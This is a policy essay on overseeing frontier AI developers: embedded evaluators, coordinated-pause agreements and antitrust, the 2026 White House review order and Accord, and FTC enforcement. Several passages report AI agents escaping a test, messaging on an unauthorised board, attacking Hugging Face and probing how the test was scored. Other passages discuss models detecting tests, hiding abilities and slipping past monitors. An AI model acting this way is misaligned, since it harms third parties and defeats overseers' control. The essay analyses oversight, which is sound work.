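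Insurance could give AI companies some of the shared interest they lack. Suppose five developers each had to pay up to $5 billion towards the damage from a major accident at any of them. If one developer's carelessness raised the probability of such an accident by 1 percentage point, it would cost each of the others an expected $50 million. That would justify spending a lot on inspectors, but it is far less than Gan's price of nearly $14 billion for a month's lead. The careless developer's rivals would therefore have a reason to inspect it, but not to slow down themselves.

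The scheme would also have to be compulsory, because otherwise the most careless developer would gain the most by staying out. Any cap on what developers pay would leave victims or taxpayers to cover the part of a very large loss that exceeded it.

The NRC's role is the hardest to reproduce without a new law. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence to run, and the NRC can order it to shut down. An American AI developer needs no such licence to train or release a model. If an inspectorate found a lapse as serious as operators sleeping in a control room, it could tell the developer's board, its insurer and the press, but no federal agency would have the NRC's power to keep the model switched off until the company fixed the problem.

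## Embedded evaluators and agreements between rival companies

INPO's inspectors visit each nuclear plant about every two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed monitoring AI companies more closely, with outside evaluators who work inside a company continuously and have roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

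Amodei proposed three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step makes the others more realistic, because nobody can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless they can check it.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this reply committed him to no specific policy.

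### Who is inside the companies

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A team from METR followed in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for other developers. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded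 team's work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms. The two companies' arrangements compare as follows.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
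| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
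| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi argues that this falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators at OpenAI cannot read its internal messages on Slack, they may talk only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. That seems right. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so it may still keep the pledge. But it has not yet given anyone the access Altman promised.

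### What each level of access can reveal

Many safety promises concern things that never leave the company, so how well anyone else can check them depends on what the company lets outsiders see.

| What the outsider can see | A promise the outsider could check | A promise the outsider could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | To publish a safety report by the day of release | To run every test the report describes |
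| A finished model | To make the model refuse to help with a biological weapon | To keep earlier versions under control inside the company |
| Internal logs and training runs | To run 40 named tests before release | Not to press the testers to hurry |
| Private interviews with staff | Not to punish people who raise concerns | To build a model that doesn't hide its abilities, since staff may not know |

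Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model reveals little. A company may lose control of a model long before release. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument.

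According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped during that test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 95 per cent of them ran an unreleased research model, so an outsider who tested only OpenAI's public models would have learned nothing about that model.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Investigators could hardly have learned that without seeing what the agents wrote. But they knew to investigate because the agents had attacked another company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have known to ask for the logs.

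An embedded team could notice such an attack earlier if it looked in the right place. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. At a minute per message, six people working 40 hours a week would need nearly five weeks to read those 70,000 messages. In practice they would search the messages with software, but they would still have to choose what to examine, and a company that knew their habits could guess what they would miss.

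### Who pays, and who decides what the public hears

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The objection is strong, because a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

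Anthropic has also discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would pay for their own work. This is better, but a nonprofit would still depend on the company for access. No law requires a developer to have embedded evaluators, and with contracts as short as OpenAI's, a company can remove an awkward evaluator by not renewing. An evaluator that hopes to return therefore has a reason to soften its criticism.

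METR has the strongest publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and may remove material only in narrow categories. Amodei promised not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Anthropic conceded this only after negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets.

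OpenAI promised Apollo, too, that it would not ask for redactions just because a finding was unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a test, and no document records the decision. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so the public would not learn what the engineer said.

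Interviews also require employees who are willing to risk talking. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. thezvi notes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI is right, their former colleagues have a new reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

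Neither company is known to have given its evaluators the power to hold back a model, so after a bad finding the evaluators can only publish it and hope that somebody acts. That may sometimes be enough. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, though it gave other reasons for doing so. INPO's inspectors could also only report, but the NRC could act on what they found.

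### Towards an auditing standard

Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a standard is needed soon.

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed method is for a developer to make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public. Apollo is examining four claims at OpenAI:

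- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

This produces a clearer result than a general review because each claim can turn out to be false. But a company that chooses its own claims may choose easy ones, as chemical companies did with their targets under Responsible Care. A proper standard would list the claims that every developer must defend.

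It would also need to state how much confidence a reader should have in the result. Accountants distinguish between "reasonable assurance", where they have done enough work to state that the accounts are right in all important respects, and "limited assurance", where they have done less and report only that nothing came up to suggest the accounts were wrong. AI evaluators have not agreed on an equivalent.

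Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, but the tiers don't measure how much confidence their findings deserve. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without permission. In the highest tier, which includes METR, they have access similar to an employee's. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. This would at least let readers judge how far to trust a report.

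### When a joint promise to slow down is illegal

Amodei's second step may conflict with competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so good intentions are no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

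If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for six months, customers would have fewer and older models to choose from. A court might well call that a restriction of output, but its view would depend largely on how the companies came to stop releasing models.

Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses four ways of arranging this.

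| How the companies come to pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Each signs with the same auditor, who tells them all to pause if one company's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help them argue for the rule of reason |
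| A law requires them to pause | None |

Felstead thinks OpenAI's Charter could also lead to an illegal agreement with a rival. OpenAI is free to stop competing with the rival whenever it likes, but the Charter commits it to start assisting the rival as well, which presumably requires the rival's consent.

Most other safety cooperation is probably legal. Felstead expects few problems if companies share reports of accidents, test one another's models or build models together for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Companies run a greater risk if they also exchange prices or release dates, because that could help them avoid competing.

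The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit their damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause.

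Cooperation can also make products worse. Carmakers that had worked together on reducing emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and European regulators fined them about $1 billion, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it, and competition law should continue to forbid that.

### Does the industry need an exemption?

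Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time, since regulations can keep out newcomers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

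Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not forbid legitimate safety work, so companies need no exemption for it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the usual precedent, covers technical information about threats but not necessarily agreements about development speed or release timing.

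David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks the law already allows agreements that prevent a catastrophe. He argues that they increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, because it allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the laboratories weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented the project as joint safety protocols with later releases as a side effect.

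Lawrence's argument is plausible, since a catastrophe would reduce output. But a company that might owe triple damages will not want to be the first to test it in court. So the officials are probably right that safety research needs no exemption, while an agreement on speed needs clearer permission than companies have now.

The Justice Department could provide some of that clarity by reviewing a specific proposal in advance or by issuing general guidelines with the FTC. The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Neither a review nor new guidelines would stop a customer or a smaller rival from suing. Congress could do more. Felstead suggests amending the research Act to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also set speed limits itself, which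 Amodei included in his November outline for a federal law. Companies that slowed down to obey such a law would not be breaking competition law.

### A conditional agreement, step by step

Suppose three equally advanced developers want to slow down for a year, but each fears being the only one to do so. If Congress has allowed them to make an agreement, they could proceed as follows.

1. Each signs a promise to keep capability research below a stated share of its computing power. The promise binds nobody until all three have signed.
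2. Each places a deposit with a bank.
3. Embedded evaluators check each company's computing records every month. They tell the other two only whether the company complied, which protects its secrets.
4. If the evaluators report a breach, an arbitrator hears the company's defence. If the arbitrator confirms the breach, the bank pays the deposit into a fund for safety research. Paying the rivals would give them a reason to make false accusations.
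5. After a confirmed breach, the other two may leave and take back their deposits.
6. If nobody has cheated after a year, the bank returns all the deposits with interest.

The deposit has to be worth more than a company could gain by cheating. At Gan's price of nearly $14 billion for a month's lead, a deposit of $14 billion would be enough if evaluators caught every cheat after it had gained one month's lead. If they caught only half of all cheats, and only after a three-month gain, the deposit would have to be about $83 billion. Good inspection is much cheaper than a deposit that large. Few companies could set aside that much cash, although they might deposit shares instead.

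A smaller deposit might also work. If a company cheated, its rivals would start racing again once they noticed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the company would lose the benefits of the agreement as well as its deposit.

American courts generally won't enforce a payment that a contract sets as a punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they usually won't enforce an agreement that breaks competition law. A company that broke the agreement could use either rule to try to recover its deposit, so Congress would have to approve both the agreement and the deposit.

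### If a rival stays outside

Requiring all three developers to sign gives one that would rather stay out a reason to join. In Gan's model, a developer does far better when all three keep the common pace than when all three race, so it gains by signing if its refusal would start a race. But if the other two would keep the common pace without it, it does best by racing alone.

The other two labs would do slightly better by going ahead without the third than by racing, so the third may suspect that they are bluffing when they say they need its signature. The public would want the two to go ahead, because that would roughly halve the probability of catastrophe.

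A rival abroad is harder to bring into an agreement. A Chinese developer is unlikely to admit American evaluators or leave billions of dollars in an American bank. The three companies could still slow down if they were far enough ahead. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and work at half speed while the Chinese developer works at full speed. They would lose half a month of their lead every month, so after a year they would still be six months ahead.

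Amodei wants to preserve that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The agreement could also end automatically if a foreign rival came within six months of the signatories. But the signatories would have poor information about that rival and a commercial reason to overestimate it. Anthropic's own promises that depend on competitors have the same weakness. The evaluators should therefore judge how close the rival is, although they would not have much better information.

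The remaining possibility is Amodei's third step, an agreement between governments. He has compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and he considers it only just possible. The first reactions were negative. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from AI governance.

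Verification would be harder than it was for missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from the air whether it is serving customers or training a more powerful model, so each country would probably have to let the other's inspectors see its computing records.

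## The 2026 White House agreements on model review and safety controls

President Trump opposes new federal laws on AI, but in 2026 his administration made two voluntary arrangements with developers. One lets the government examine the most capable models before release. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies described how they should control their models. Neither sets a penalty for a company that ignores it, though the government has other ways to pressure developers.

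### Government review before release

Trump set up the review in an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a three-step process.

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after secret tests of the model's hacking abilities.
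2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

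The order concentrates on hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers might not be covered. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) defends this focus, arguing that testers can tell fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw, while tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are more contested.

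A developer can skip the review without breaking any rule. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under the order.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". In September, 28 organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by the AI policy group ARI (2026),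 they accept that some parts may need to stay secret but argue that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Hiding the tests themselves makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Keeping the procedure secret is much harder to justify, since outsiders then can't tell whether a company skipped a step or released a model despite a danger officials had found.

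### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the review is voluntary in name only because the government can punish a company that refuses.

His main evidence comes from June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after Trump signed the order. Export controls normally restrict supply to foreigners, but the public lost all access to the models, perhaps because it is hard to tell which users of an online service are foreign. Forlini reports that Anthropic worked with the government on the models' security before they became available again.

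Two weeks later, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI launched it fully on 9 July, 13 days later, after Axios had reported that the administration had approved the release.

Conner also points to government contracts. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in their dispute over military use, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work soon afterwards. A company that had seen this would think carefully before refusing a government request, even if compliance was voluntary.

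These events show that the government could hold up a release without the framework, which the administration had not yet finished. For the largest developers, which sell to the government and can't risk having a new model withdrawn, "licensing" therefore fairly describes how the pressure feels.

The opposing view is that a determined developer can ignore the order. Just Security argues that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a company that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or no longer willing to cooperate. The Strategist's *Not regulation. Not even oversight. Trump’s AI order won’t be enough* (2026) likewise warns against mistaking the order for regulation. Both articles appeared within days of the order, before the export controls, so they don't answer Conner's evidence. But they are right about what happens if a company refuses. Under a licensing law, releasing the model without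 a licence would be illegal. Under the current arrangement, officials have to find another power and may have to defend its use in court. If the developer had already published the model's weights, a court victory would come too late to prevent the release.

The pressure also does not make companies keep their own safety promises. A developer that kept them all could still face export controls, and one that broke several could still be approved. Conner worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for personal or political reasons. He accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that the government may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to create that power openly, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

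### How the six companies worded the Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The Accord's commitments vary in strength from sentence to sentence.

| Wording | What it concerns | How firm it is |
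|---|---|---|
| "we believe each company should implement" | Four layers of controls and audits | An opinion about what companies ought to do |
| "will meet regularly" | Agreeing on standards and best practices | A definite promise, but only to hold meetings |
| "it may make sense to codify" | Turning the four layers into law later | No promise |
| "are committed to doing this" | Implementing the controls and audits | A promise with no date or measure |

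A former official who negotiated foreign-investment agreements for the government noted in Homeland Security News Wire that the word "will" appears only in the promise to meet. But the last phrase in the table is nearly as strong. "This" in that phrase refers to the controls and audits, so a company that never hired an auditor could not use the earlier "should" as an excuse. It could still say that it was committed to hiring one but had not yet done so.

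### The four layers

Each layer is meant to catch what the one before it misses.

| Layer | Its job | What a company could do and still claim to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems | Set its own danger thresholds, since the controls only have to be "robust" |
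| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Put the team under the manager responsible for the next release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Limit what the auditor sees and keep the findings private |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find | Release a model while the repair is still under way |

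The Accord's design resembles American rules on company accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires large listed companies to assess their financial controls, have an outside auditor check them, and maintain an independent audit committee. The AI companies copied these layers into the Accord, but left out the detailed standards for auditors, the public board that inspects auditors' work, and the threat of prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

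The missing standard matters most for the auditor, who must check whether controls operate "as intended", presumably by the company. If a company assigns an employee to read 1 per cent of its AI agents' logs each week, the auditor could confirm that she does so and report that the control works, even though nobody reads the other 99 per cent.

The board committee may be the most useful layer. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Under the Accord, directors would hear directly from the safety teams and auditors, so executives would find it harder to hide a warning. But the companies did not give the committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee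 has. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who defied him could lose their seats.

The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. It also had no deadlines when the companies signed it.

### The dates from December

A White House task force oversees the Accord. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks.

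On 3 December, task force members met the companies to agree on dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. Reuters quotes the White House statement, whose wording again varies.

| Milestone | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
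| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

The deadlines are an improvement because anyone can now tell when a company has missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord, which Semafor still describes as nonbinding.

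The wording is softest for the board committee, so a company whose directors first met in March could still say that it had aimed for January. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no standards to check the company against. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. The shared standards that the companies promised to work on in their regular meetings have no deadline.

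Anthropic and OpenAI may need to do little to meet the auditor deadline, because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" and both companies already have outside evaluators. Any signatory without one will have to do more.

### The foreign-investment test

In Homeland Security News Wire, the former official proposes judging the Accord by the legal standard for CFIUS agreements on foreign investment, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

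The Accord could be effective if companies adopt strong controls, since poor control of agents during tests led to the attack on Hugging Face. But it does not require strong controls, and the official points out that companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead are unchanged.

Since December, the Accord has become partly verifiable. Whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a question of fact, although the public may have to take the company's word for it. The quality of the controls can't be verified, because there is no common standard to check them against.

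Under the Accord, each company monitors its own models, and its teams and auditors report to a committee of its board. Separately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the task force told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some of theirs. Officials would then learn of an escape, but not of a control that was failing before anything escaped.

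The Accord fails on enforcement. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its agreement. In 2024 it disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million, partly for failing to promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. CFIUS also has leverage from the start, because companies want their deals approved and the president can block them. AI developers did not need the Accord to release their next models. The government could have made the Accord a condition of federal contracts, which officials could then have enforced, but it did not.

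### Could the FTC treat a broken pledge as deception?

The FTC could give the Accord some legal force by treating a broken pledge as deception. It would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that a customer lost money. The airline passengers who sued over privacy policies failed partly because they had no such loss.

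A promise is not deceptive merely because a company later fails to keep it. But the FTC has long argued that a company that publishes a privacy promise and then acts against it misleads customers who took the promise as a description of its practices. The same reasoning could apply to the words "committed to doing this".

The FTC would have a strong case against a signatory that told customers an independent auditor checks its models but had never hired one. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor and shown it very little, because the companies never agreed how much an auditor should see. A case over a claim to have "robust" controls would be weaker still, because a court might treat the word as an opinion.

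The FTC would also have to show that consumers cared about the commitments. The signatories made this easier by writing in the Accord that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg also posted that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology. A company that makes such statements would struggle to argue later that nobody was supposed to rely on the commitments. The December dates are less useful to the FTC because they come from a White House statement, so a company could deny having promised them to consumers.

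Kelley Drye's argument for enforcing the 2023 pledges this way is stronger for the Accord, because it is easier to check whether a company hired an auditor than whether it kept most of its 2023 promises. The main legal objection is that deception requires a definite misleading statement. That objection is strong when a company says only what it "believes" or "should" do, but weak when it makes a false claim about an auditor.

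FTC enforcement also faces a political objection. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force that oversees the Accord, so he would be suing companies over an agreement he helps run. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But Ferguson will know better than most regulators what the companies agreed to.

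Even if the FTC won, the company would probably pay nothing at first. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, not to mislead consumers again. In 2021 the US Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money in court, and its remaining options are narrower. A company that breaks an order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

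Seven years is a long time in AI, but many of the FTC's privacy orders also require an outside assessor to check the company every two years. A similar order could legally require an AI developer to have the auditor it had promised voluntarily.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the Accord. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation on 30 September, the day after the signing. A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry, including METR, the nonprofit that had examined incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic.

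On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long according to Infobae. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

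By 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. No case is publicly known to have followed. The incidents behind the inquiry began in the summer, so any deception case over them would have to rely mainly on statements companies made before the Accord.

Ferguson has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. That makes it harder for a developer to blame its model, but it also suggests he may be more interested in the harm than in whether the company broke a safety promise.

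The inquiry has already had some effect on Anthropic, which warned prospective shareholders that it could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It may also make evaluators more cautious. A small nonprofit may hesitate to help a developer investigate an incident if doing so can lead to a demand from the FTC, although its records could be the agency's best evidence.

### The case for the Accord

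The Accord's defenders can reasonably point to its speed. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, whereas New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect only in January 2027. Congress has been slower still. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that changes in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI.

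All six companies accepted the same text, which is also unusual. Meta had refused to sign Europe's code of practice, and xAI did not make the 2023 pledges. If every leading developer pays for an auditor, none falls behind by doing so. The agreement does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, or any foreign developer. Hiring an auditor is a much smaller burden than months of delay, so the companies' agreement is little evidence of whether they would agree to slow down.

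The signatories disagree with the administration about what should come next. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as already done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Zuckerberg also described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

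The Accord could influence the law even if Congress does nothing. Someone suing a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often look at what the industry considers good practice. If an AI agent damaged someone's business and its developer had no working controls, the victim's lawyer could use the Accord to show that the developer's own chief executive had called such controls "critical". The victim would still have to prove that the lack of controls caused the damage.

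A federal law would do more. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. But if the bill simply made the four layers compulsory, its opponents would struggle to find a signatory willing to testify that outside audits were unnecessary.
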